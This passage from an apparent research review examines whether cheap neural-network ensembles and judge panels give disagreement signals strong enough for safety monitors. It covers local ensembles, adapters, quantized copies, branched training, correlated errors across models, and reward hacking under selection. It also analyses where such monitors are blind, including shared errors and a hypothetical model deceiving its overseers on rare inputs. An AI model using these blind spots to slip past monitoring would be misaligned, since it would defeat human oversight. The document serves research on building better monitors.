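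Madras and colleagues first checked the score against real ensembles. They trained twenty networks from different seeds on each of four small tabular datasets, such as measurements of wines. The correlation between the score and the networks' disagreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. That is encouraging, but they averaged the score over all twenty networks before comparing it with the disagreement, so a single network's score could correlate less well.

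Their hardest test used photographs of celebrities. They chose a label for the network to learn, either "male" or "attractive", and an unrelated attribute, either glasses or a hat. They trained it only on photographs in which the two matched, so that, for instance, every man wore glasses and no woman did. A network could do equally well on these by learning the label or by learning to spot glasses. In half of the test photographs the two did not match, and a useful score would pick those out.

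The last three columns give the AUROC for doing so.

| Label and matching attribute | Error, match intact | Error, match broken | Network's own lack of confidence | Local ensemble, from the loss | Local ensemble, from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 3% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attractive, glasses | 1% | 90% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
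| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The networks had error rates of 90% or more, so they had evidently learned to look for glasses and hats. This is a small case of misgeneralization, and the scores did not detect it consistently. The version based on the loss computes the sensitivity of the loss for each possible label and keeps the smallest value. It did fairly well when the label was "male", but barely improved on the network's own confidence, and Madras and colleagues observe that these two scores rise and fall together. When the label was "attractive", both were worse than guessing. The version based on the prediction estimates disagreement most directly, but its best result was 0.58, and in the first row it tended to give lower scores to the photographs that the network got wrong.

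A likely reason is that the method only explores networks close to one solution, though the experiment doesn't test this. Small changes to a network that detects glasses mostly give other networks that detect glasses. Madras and colleagues accept that trained ensembles can capture separate solutions that their method cannot. They also suspect that some of these networks had not converged to a minimum, as the calculation assumes they had. They didn't test a trained ensemble on these photographs, so we don't know whether five separately trained networks would have done better or would all have learned to detect glasses too.

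### Small heads as samples from a posterior

There is also a theoretical argument for cheap ensembles. Safety researchers want a monitor that estimates, from a large model's internal values, whether a proposed action would cause harm. People can label the easy cases reliably, but the monitor has to work on hard ones. An ideal Bayesian monitor would keep every rule that fits the easy labels, weight each by its posterior probability, and block an action when the rules predicting harm had enough total weight. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "cautious scientist" AI along these lines.

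One reply to the proposal is that an ordinary ensemble already comes close. The team would leave the large model alone and train several small heads, which are little networks that take its internal values as input. The argument has three premises:

1. The random starting weights act as a prior, and training a head from them is roughly the same as drawing one sample from the posterior.
2. A modest number of samples is enough.
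3. Most of the useful uncertainty is about how to read the large model's internal values, so the heads are the only part worth training more than once.

The first premise has some support. Gillis and Trappenberg describe several studies that link ensembles of full networks to Bayesian averaging. One study shows that an ensemble approximates the posterior if a penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior. Ordinary training has no such penalty. They also report that near-exact sampling, which takes an extreme amount of compute, has confirmed that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the true posterior.

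The premise is false for the simplest head. A linear head trained by logistic regression, with the usual penalty on large weights, has exactly one best setting of its weights. Every run on the same labels reaches that setting wherever it starts, so the ensemble members are identical and never disagree. The Bayesian posterior for the same head still has some width, but a team can approximate it directly with little compute and so doesn't need the ensemble. Heads with a hidden layer can reach different weights on different runs, but how faithfully they represent the posterior is an empirical question.

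The second premise depends on how rare the worrying hypotheses are. If a fraction q of the posterior predicts harm, then N independent samples all miss that fraction with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 20%, five samples miss it 33% of the time. For q = 1%, they miss it 95% of the time, and a team would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including one that predicts harm. Nobody will train 300 large models, but 300 small heads on one model are affordable. This is perhaps the best argument for cheap ensembles, because five expensive members would usually miss a hypothesis that rare.

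Supporters of the argument acknowledge that drawing more samples creates its own problem. The rule "report harm whenever a person would be confused" may fit the easy labels as well as the intended rule does. It would then keep some posterior weight and predict harm in many of the hard cases, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any rare hypothesis predicted harm would raise one almost all the time. Exact Bayesian methods have this problem as much as ensembles do. Supporters also expect posterior samples to differ little in practice, because they think a large network already behaves like an ensemble. If so, a few members are enough to estimate the average prediction, but an alarm would have little disagreement to detect.

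The third premise is the weakest. The last-layer results of Ovadia and colleagues count against it. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a later study in which last-layer dropout improved on a single network's confidence but recovered only part of the benefit of full dropout or a deep ensemble. Heads separate at the latest possible point, and members that separate later generally disagree less. However, the networks in these studies learned their features from one modest dataset. A large pretrained model has much richer features, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that strong pretrained features can dramatically improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't show that those features also contain what a monitor needs to recognise deception.

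### Newer evidence

The results most favourable to cheap ensembles of pretrained models come from adapters. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) builds its members from LoRA adapters on the attention layers of one pretrained network. The paper reports that this method beats BatchEnsemble, matches or exceeds the accuracy of an explicit ensemble of full networks, and is better calibrated. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Türkoğlu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for a related method that adds less than 1% to the parameter count.

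These results show that shared pretraining need not make an ensemble less accurate or worse calibrated, but not that the adapters would disagree when the shared network is confidently wrong. Calibration is an average over many inputs, so a few shared errors hardly affect it. The range of tasks was also narrow. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which applies adapter ensembles to farm images, points out that earlier evaluations of LoRA ensembles covered only image classification and language benchmarks.

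Gillis and Trappenberg are less enthusiastic in their 2026 survey. They rate last-layer ensembles low to moderate at detecting unfamiliar inputs and moderate on calibration, where "moderate" means better than a single network's confidence but worse than a deep ensemble. They inferred that rating largely from how the methods work, and they leave open whether varying the last layer can recover most of the benefit of a full ensemble. They rate Masksembles moderate on both, citing Durasov and colleagues, though the near-equal scores in that paper suggest a higher rating.

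The survey gives its top rating for detection to some methods that aren't ensembles. These train one network so that unusual inputs get unusual internal values, then measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. On standard image tests they are about as good as deep ensembles and need only a single pass. This supports using the resources for extra members elsewhere, at least for inputs that look unfamiliar. A distance-based method would presumably miss an ordinary-looking input on which the learned rule and the intended one give different answers.

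The ensemble that takes the least compute in this literature needs no training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) asked whether a second, more coarsely rounded copy of a model could expose the first copy's mistakes. They ran two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and the score was the probability that a 6-bit copy assigned to the other answers.

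For the smaller model, this score picked out wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer, which requires no extra computation, reached 0.682. Combining the second copy's signals with the first copy's confidence raised the AUROC to 0.691. For the larger model, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.766 and 0.767, and the combination reached 0.770. These results agree with Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little to the uncertainty of individual models.

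A monitor most needs help with confident mistakes, and the second copy was no better than plain entropy at detecting them. Among the third of questions on which the smaller model was most certain, 29.5% of its answers were wrong. On these questions, the second copy's score had an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.673 for plain entropy. Adding more copies, each rounded more coarsely, gave worse results. The mutual information among four 4-bit copies had an AUROC of 0.500, the same as guessing, because the rounding had damaged each copy so much that their disagreement no longer reflected the question.

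Khan and T found a better use for the extra computation. Asking the same 8-bit copy again with the answer options in a different order gave an AUROC of 0.732 overall and 0.755 on the confident third. Evidently, changing the input can expose an error that a small change to the weights does not. If a larger model was available, sending it the questions with the highest entropy worked better still. For the same total memory traffic, this policy got 59.3% of questions right, compared with 54.7% for sending questions based on the second copy's score. So the study supports using the extra computation elsewhere, but it gives little reason to trust the disagreement of an ensemble that takes very little computation.

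### Which results concern surface shift only

Durasov and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues tested on surface shift and on new classes or topics that differ visibly from the training data. Mühlematter and colleagues' claims are about accuracy and calibration in classification. Khan and T mostly used ordinary exam questions. When they fitted their combined score on one subject area and tested it on another, the second copy's signals improved the AUROC by 0.005 on average. Only Madras and colleagues' experiment with celebrity photographs separated the learned rule from the intended one, and it tested an estimate of disagreement calculated from a single network. None of the experiments used deception-relevant contexts or adversarial inputs, so the claim that cheap ensembles are good enough for those is an extrapolation from easier cases.

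## The view that members must be trained independently

Monte Carlo dropout, snapshots and adapters all make their members by varying one trained or partly trained network. Supporters of independent training argue that these variants give the same answer on nearly every input, so their agreement is weak evidence, and that models must be trained separately to give different answers. Independent ensembles had already done better in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, but it compared accuracy and calibration, not disagreement. Other researchers have measured disagreement directly, in image classifiers and recently in language models, and have estimated how much of it is lost when members share training.

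### Variants of one solution and separate solutions

The argument is based on the loss landscape. Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the training loss is the height of the landscape at that point. Training moves the network downhill into a basin, a region of low loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed in *Deep Ensembles* that dropout and similar methods sample a single basin, while separate random starts lead to different basins whose networks compute different functions.

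The claim about functions needs evidence, because two networks can have different weights and identical outputs. Reordering the hidden units, for example, changes the weights but no prediction. Fort and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights and counted the images on which two networks chose different classes. Copies saved along one training run made similar predictions. Networks trained from different random weights disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other. To test dropout, they removed random units from a trained network at various rates. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original network and did not overlap with those of any other run.

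Bad networks disagree a lot simply because they make many mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the share of differing predictions by the error rate. Take two networks that are each right 90% of the time on ten classes and whose mistakes are unrelated. They differ on

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 = 18.9%

of images, which gives a score of 1.89. Real independent networks fell short of this ceiling. At a given accuracy, though, they were more diverse than anything sampled around one solution, dropout included, and the gap grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

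Independent networks' lead in disagreement also grew under surface shift. They had the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by a wider margin than on clean ones. On photographs of house numbers, the divergence was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.153 for networks taken from one training run, and only 0.087 and 0.034 for two methods that drew weights from a bell curve fitted around one solution. These figures are better evidence about warnings than the near-equal AUROCs for Masksembles because they measure disagreement rather than total uncertainty. The house-number result is still limited, because those images look nothing like the training photographs.

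### Exceptions to the rule

Results for BatchEnsemble fit this view closely. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a four-member BatchEnsemble on handwritten digits. Its members were nearly identical and hardly ever disagreed, whether the images were familiar, shifted or unfamiliar, while independent networks of the same design disagreed substantially. Wen and colleagues had also reported a gap between BatchEnsemble and independent networks, and attributed it to the limited changes that two vectors can make to a matrix, but they expected BatchEnsemble to be more diverse than dropout.

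Other single-run methods do much better. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) trains several subnetworks inside one network, each with its own input and output, and reports that their predictions are as diverse as those of independently trained networks. In *NeuroTrails* (2025), several sparse heads branch off a shared trunk. The heads of its most accurate model gave conflicting predictions on 14.6% of test samples, compared with 15.4% for a full ensemble. So disagreement doesn't require separate runs, at least on ordinary test data. In both designs the members have separate parts from the first training step, which may be why their predictions stay different.

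In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) challenged the geometric picture. They partly trained one image classifier, then continued from that checkpoint several times with the examples in different orders. If the split comes late enough, the resulting networks lie in one basin, meaning that blending their weights does not reduce accuracy. A split only a few passes into training can be late enough. In another version, each continued network also learned to imitate one member of an independently trained ensemble. The table shows the results for ensembles of five on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

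| Ensemble | Average member accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.7 points |
| Split from one checkpoint | 73.5% | 75.9% | 2.4 points |
| Split, then trained to imitate independent members | 75.3% | 77.6% | 2.2 points |

Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough diversity for an ensemble nearly as accurate as an independent one, though ordinary training doesn't find it. The last column suggests a less favourable reading for anyone building an alarm, because imitation improved each member without increasing the gain from pooling them. The same happened on their other two image collections. That gain is only a rough proxy for disagreement, but here it shows no sign that imitation restored any. Imitation also doesn't reduce the training needed, since the independent ensemble has to be trained first.

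### How quickly shared training removes disagreement

Lion and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree less the later they split. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise found that disturbing a training run early changes the final network's behaviour more than disturbing it late. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo expressed this pattern as a formula in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026).

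They trained small Transformers that predict text one byte at a time, which for English is roughly one character. With only 256 possible bytes, the models could be tiny, from 0.9 million to 170 million parameters, so the researchers could afford many complete runs. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each size they did the following:

1. They trained a parent model and saved its weights and the state of its optimizer after b bytes of text per parameter, where b was 1, 5, 25 or 125.
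2. They restarted from each saved state with the remaining text in a different order. All the weights could still change. Parent and branch both finished at T = 200 bytes per parameter, having seen the same text.
3. They trained another model from different random weights, with its own text order throughout. This model and the parent made up the independently trained pair, with no shared pretraining.

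To measure spread, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the members' predictions by averaging log probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. For two members with predictions q₁ and q₂, the spread on one input is then

ρ = −ln Σ √(q₁(y) q₂(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible next bytes y. If two members give one of two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the spread is 1.61. If they give 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02. The researchers averaged this over a large sample of text and divided the branched pair's spread by the independent pair's. The result, R, is the share of spread that survives. On web pages from August 2026, the lost share followed

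1 − R ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the two models have in common. Because the exponent is close to one half, sharing four times as much training nearly doubles the loss.

The last two columns of the next table give the training compute saved when members share a fraction f of their training. Two members save f/2 of the total, and five save 4f/5.

| Training in common | Spread lost | Compute saved, two members | Compute saved, five members |
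|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% | 72% |

A team with five members that shares the first tenth of training therefore loses almost a third of the spread to save only 8% of the compute. Raising the shared portion from 50% to 90% saves another 32 points of compute and loses only another 19 points of spread. If the law holds for five members as it does for two, a team should either separate its members almost at the start or share nearly all of training and accept that most of the disagreement is gone.

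The results also show that different starting weights are not essential in the five larger models, provided the members spend nearly all of training apart. This corrects a common way of stating the case for independent training. Branches that split off after 0.5% of training had the same starting weights as their parent and differed afterwards only in the order of the text. On held-out educational text, they still kept 90% to 95% of the spread among independently trained members. Fort and colleagues had found that differences between image classifiers came more from starting weights than from data order, though data order added to them, especially at high learning rates. The two findings are compatible, because either source may produce most of the available disagreement without the other.

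### How far the law can be trusted

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured only four shared fractions, 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5%, so the figure for 90% is an extrapolation. At 100%, the formula gives a loss of 86%, but the true loss must be 100% because the two models are identical. The researchers had one parent and one independent reference per size, so an unusual reference run would distort all four ratios for that size. They left the smallest model out of the fit because its earliest branch had slightly more spread than the independent pair, which made the loss negative, so they could not take its logarithm.

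The formula has no term for model size, but size mattered when members split late in training. When members shared 62.5% of their training, the share of spread that remained rose from 25% in a model of about 3 million parameters to 38% in the largest. If that trend continued, late branching would reduce spread less in a large language model than the formula implies, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

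All the branching measurements are on next-byte prediction over ordinary web text, with no surface shift of the kind in the image benchmarks and no safety-relevant novelty. Fort and colleagues found that the advantage of independent networks grew on shifted images, so the losses on unfamiliar text might be larger than the law predicts. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from image models to language models.

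### Adapters lose still more

Fine-tuning adapters on a finished language model splits the members about as late as possible and also restricts how far they can move. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested both together. They froze the parent at 125 bytes per parameter and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text, with different seeds and text orders. The adapter pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of full branches from the same checkpoint. They had 9% to 18% of the spread of independent pairs, depending on model size and adapter rank, which limits how complex a correction the adapters can learn. Even at a rank of half the model's width, adapters had less than half the spread of a full branch.

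Higher-rank adapters predicted better, but even two pooled adapters had a higher loss than a single full continuation. The adapters were worse models that also disagreed less, which is bad for an alarm that relies on disagreement. Some of this may come from the training recipe. The full branches kept their optimizer's state, while the adapters began with a fresh optimizer and a learning rate chosen on one of the smaller models. The adapters also continued the parent's task. Adapters that learn a new task from a few labelled examples, such as spotting false reports, might disagree more because the examples leave more of the task unspecified.

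These results seem to contradict Mühlematter and colleagues, who found that adapter ensembles matched explicit ensembles of full networks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain that the explicit ensemble in that study also started from a shared pretrained backbone. The comparison therefore shows that adapters lose little relative to five full fine-tunings, but it doesn't measure what all the members lost by sharing pretraining.

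### Snapshots, dropout and masks

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test snapshot ensembles, and their formula doesn't apply to them directly. In the five-cycle schedule of Huang and colleagues, the last two snapshots share 160 of 200 passes. For two branches with that much shared training, the formula would predict a loss of 78%. But the later snapshot is trained from the earlier one, whereas two branches train in parallel, and the jump in the learning rate between snapshots may move the network into another basin.

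Fort and colleagues made the closest measurement, using a related method with a cyclical learning rate and added noise. They ran three cycles of 50 passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the disagreement between cycles with that between independent runs. The cycles produced quite different networks, but the independent runs were reliably more diverse.

Ordinary test images give a similar ranking. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) measured how many independently trained networks are needed to match the prediction quality of an ensemble that takes less compute to train. For snapshot ensembles on the two CIFAR datasets, this number rose almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. Dropout matched only a few independent networks, even with dozens of passes. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles levelled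 off too, possibly because of a poorly chosen learning-rate schedule. The study measured prediction quality on familiar data and did not measure disagreement or test unfamiliar inputs.

Snapshots probably disagree more than dropout variants and less than independent models. How much depends on how long the cycles last and how high the learning rate jumps. Fort and colleagues' results are the better guide for dropout, because its members never train separately. Masked ensembles are harder to place. Fixed masks give each member some weights of its own from the first step, much as separate subnetworks do, so Masksembles with little overlap between masks may keep more disagreement than dropout does. Neither Fort and colleagues nor Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this.

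### Average disagreement and different rules

More disagreement helps a monitor only if it occurs on the right inputs, and there is some evidence that it does on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much a model was missing at each point in a text by comparing its prediction with that of a larger reference model. In the largest models they tested from three public families, all pretrained separately from different seeds, disagreement accounted for 27% to 35% of the variation in that gap. The entropy of a single model accounted for 12% to 27%, and for less than disagreement in every family. This is a better result for disagreement than Abe and colleagues or Khan and T obtained with other models and tasks. Among the small byte-level models, however, entropy did better at every size.

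An average can also hide the cases that matter for safety. Suppose two models contradict each other at 0.99 and 0.01 on one input in ten thousand, and one of them would deceive its overseers on that input. That disagreement adds about 0.00016 to the average spread. The largest independent pair in the branching experiment had an average spread of about 0.012, so losing that disagreement would lower the average by little more than 1%. Conversely, an adapter ensemble could lose most of its average spread and still keep that disagreement.

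Checking whether members follow different rules is a more direct test than any measure of average spread. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with an added cue, such as a box, that was correlated with the right label, then altered the cue to see which networks relied on it. Two networks responded to the altered pictures in the same way when their weights could be blended along a straight line without raising the loss, and differently when the loss rose in between. Relying on the box instead of the object is a simple case of misgeneralization, so this result supports the worry about cheap ensembles. Variants within one basin would all follow the cue, so disagreement among them would not reveal the error. This may also explain why Madras and colleagues' local ensembles missed the photographs in which glasses no longer matched the label.

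But a shared starting point doesn't always confine members to one basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) fine-tuned language models from the same pretrained weights on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. The fine-tuned models fell into a small set of basins, and models in different basins tended to generalize differently when the kind of text changed. Fine-tuning with several seeds can be enough to produce members with different rules, if more than one rule can be reached from the pretrained weights. A team can check for this with little compute by blending the weights of two fine-tuned members and seeing whether the loss rises. If it doesn't, the two probably follow the same rule. A rise suggests that their rules may differ, though both members may still share a mistake they acquired in pretraining.

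## The view that no ensemble sees the errors its members share

Training models separately changes only the part of their error that depends on chance, so five separate runs can still learn the same wrong rule. This is the basis for the pessimistic view of ensembles, which a short calculation makes precise.

### The shared part and the individual part

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the case of judges, which are models that score another model's responses. Suppose J judges score a response whose true quality is q, all on the same scale. Judge j gives

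r_j = q + c + u_j,

where c is the error that all the judges make on this response and u_j is the error that only judge j makes. The average score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average:

D = (1/J) Σ (r_j − r̄)² = (1/J) Σ (u_j − ū)².

The shared error c cancels out of D, as does q. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but leaves c unchanged.

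Suppose five judges score a response that deserves a 5. If they give it 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2, their average is 3 points too high and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.02. If they give it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their average is exactly right and their disagreement is 2. An alarm based on disagreement would flag the second set of scores and pass the first.

Over many responses, let each judge's error have variance σ² and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors. In this model ρ is the fraction of the error variance that the judges share. Then

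error variance of the average = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement and the error in the average always add up to σ². For judges of a given quality, any fall in disagreement therefore raises the error in the average by the same amount. The table shows this for five judges with an error variance of 1. The last column is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of judges with unrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate.

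| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding members hardly helps when their errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, going from five judges to a thousand lowers the error variance only from 0.92 to 0.90. Cheap ensembles tend to have more correlated errors, because members that share most of their training lose most of their disagreement without becoming more accurate.

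High disagreement can also be harmless. If one judge scores every response to a question lower than the other judges do by the same amount, the scores differ but the judge's ranking of the responses doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab include a separate term for such offsets, and warn that putting the judges on a common scale overall does not remove the offsets on individual questions.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

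Variance is only one statistic, so someone might hope that a cleverer one would expose c. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores can do so without further assumptions. The proof is brief:

1. Start with any true qualities and errors that would produce the observed scores.
2. Pick any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero. Add h to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error.
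3. Each score is the sum of a quality and an error, so every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores.

The same set of scores is consistent with almost any shared error. Suppose five judges all give fluent reports an 8 and clumsy ones a 6. The scores would be the same whether the fluent reports were really better, or were worse and all five judges were overrating the style.

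This result applies to every ensemble, however its members were made. But it doesn't show that shared errors are large, and it covers only the information in the scores. A person who checks some of the reports, or a program that verifies an answer, can supply information the scores lack.

Such outside checks have errors too, and these can look like errors of the ensemble. If a check is off by a random amount with variance τ², comparing the judges with it adds τ² to the apparent error variance of every judge and to the apparent covariance between every two judges' errors. For the five judges with a correlation of 0.2, a check with an error variance of 1 makes the correlation appear to be 0.6 and the error variance of their average appear to be 1.36 instead of 0.36. Their disagreement stays at 0.64. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks can remove this distortion if the checks' errors are unrelated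 to each other and to the judges' errors. A human label and an exact verifier might meet that condition, but two similar language models probably wouldn't.

Even knowing how often each pair of members fails together is not enough. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an example with three models, each wrong half the time, in which any two are both wrong a quarter of the time. That is just what one would expect of unrelated errors. Yet two quite different patterns fit these numbers:

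| How many of the three are wrong | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 of questions | Never |
| Exactly one | Never | 3/4 of questions |
| Exactly two | 3/4 of questions | Never |
| All three | Never | 1/4 of questions |

On yes-or-no questions, the models disagree three quarters of the time in both patterns. When they all agree, they are always right in the first pattern and always wrong in the second. An engineer who measured every pairwise correlation would find zero in both cases, and so could not tell whether the unanimous answers were right or wrong.

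### Searching for a high score

Shared errors do more damage when a process selects for them. A developer may generate K responses and keep the one with the highest average score, or train a model towards high scores, which is a more powerful version of the same search. The highest-scoring response may be good, or the judges may overrate it.

Afrin and Shihab limit the damage under the assumption that large errors are no more common than in a bell curve with variance v. For any positive number λ, the largest of K such errors is then at most, on average,

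(ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

expected overrating of the winner ≤ √(2 v ln K),

plus any offset that applies equally to all responses to that question. The true quality that the developer loses by keeping the wrong response is at most twice this bound on average.

If the errors follow a bell curve exactly, v is the error variance of the average from the table above. With a correlation of 0.2, five judges overrate the best of 10 responses by at most 1.29 and the best of 10,000 by at most 2.58, in units of one judge's typical error. With a correlation of 0.9, the limits are 2.06 and 4.12. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from 10 responses to 10,000 only doubles it. But it keeps growing as more responses are searched, and adding judges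 cannot bring v below the variance of the error they share.

These are only upper limits. The largest of K independent bell-curve errors does grow at this rate, but Afrin and Shihab don't show that the loss of quality does. They simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with 50,000 questions for each. The average overrating reached at most 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality reached at most 12% of its limit. In their audits of real reward models, averaging several judges reduced the overrating compared with single judges.

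The same model implies that disagreement between judges would be a poor alarm for overrated responses, though this is an inference and not one of the paper's results. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated, the error of their average is statistically independent of the differences between them. The response with the highest average out of 10,000 will therefore show no more disagreement, on average, than one picked at random, although the judges probably overrate it far more. Real errors may not fit these assumptions, and a search that exploits one judge's peculiar weakness would leave visible disagreement.

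### Mistakes common to models from different companies

How much error real models share has to be measured. Models from different companies should be a favourable case for ensembles, because they are usually pretrained separately, often with different architectures and data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice exam question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

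Models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

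Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. This matters little for an alarm triggered by disagreement, which stays off when the models agree for any reason. Errors in the answer key would be a more serious problem. Where the key is wrong, the most accurate models would tend to agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong, which could account for some of the reported rise in shared mistakes as accuracy increases.

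Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar rise with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must often agree just because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected of unrelated models that are equally accurate:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

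Suppose two models each put an average of 90% probability on the right answer to questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.813. If the observed agreement is 0.87, CAPA is about 0.3. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and a CAPA of one means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both of their question sets. On harder questions, the models' mistakes were only slightly more similar, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so the results don't show whether the rise continued in newer models.

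The similarity also affected how models judged one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. This is probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, a mechanism Kim and colleagues describe. A safety monitor that shares blind spots with the system it monitors has the same weakness.

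Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a whole panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for equivalent members gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

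The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these mistakes were in the same direction, with the models seeing contradictions that most people did not. Kohli estimated the items' difficulty from how much the 100 people disagreed. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely.

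Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement would have worked as an alarm. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 290 of those. Sending every split vote to a person would therefore have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have meant referring 681 items. No threshold on disagreement could have caught the other 29 errors, because they were unanimous. Disagreement would have worked fairly well for everyday mistakes, but this is weaker evidence about rare and dangerous ones, which could be concentrated among the 29.

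Some of the answers counted as errors are also differences of opinion. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the majority label is noisy in a way that makes errors look more correlated than they are. Neither this study nor the two from 2025 tested misgeneralization, deception-relevant contexts or adversarial inputs. They show that separate companies and separate pretraining don't make errors independent, even on ordinary questions.

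### The 2022 challenge to disagreement

Abe and colleagues had already raised doubts about disagreement in 2022, when they found that it hardly differs between familiar and shifted images on which the ensemble members are equally unsure. They trained ten kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each from five random seeds and with no shared pretraining. They tested them only on surface shift.

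Their control for the members' own uncertainty depends on an exact split. If a prediction's uncertainty is 1 − Σ p(c)², then

uncertainty of the pooled prediction = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members.

Ensemble members can disagree more when they are unsure, so Abe and colleagues estimated the expected variance among members at each level of average uncertainty and compared familiar images with shifted ones. In their main examples, the variances differed by about 1%. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, they shuffled the familiar and shifted images together 100 times, and many of the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Variance was considerably higher on shifted images for a few combinations of network and heavy corruption, but not consistently.

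A true Bayesian posterior can behave differently. A Gaussian process, whose exact posterior is easy to compute, was fitted for comparison to 25 points on one side of a line. Its variance was much higher on the side without data, even where the expected noise was the same. The earlier result therefore reflects a limitation of neural-network ensembles, not of disagreement as such.

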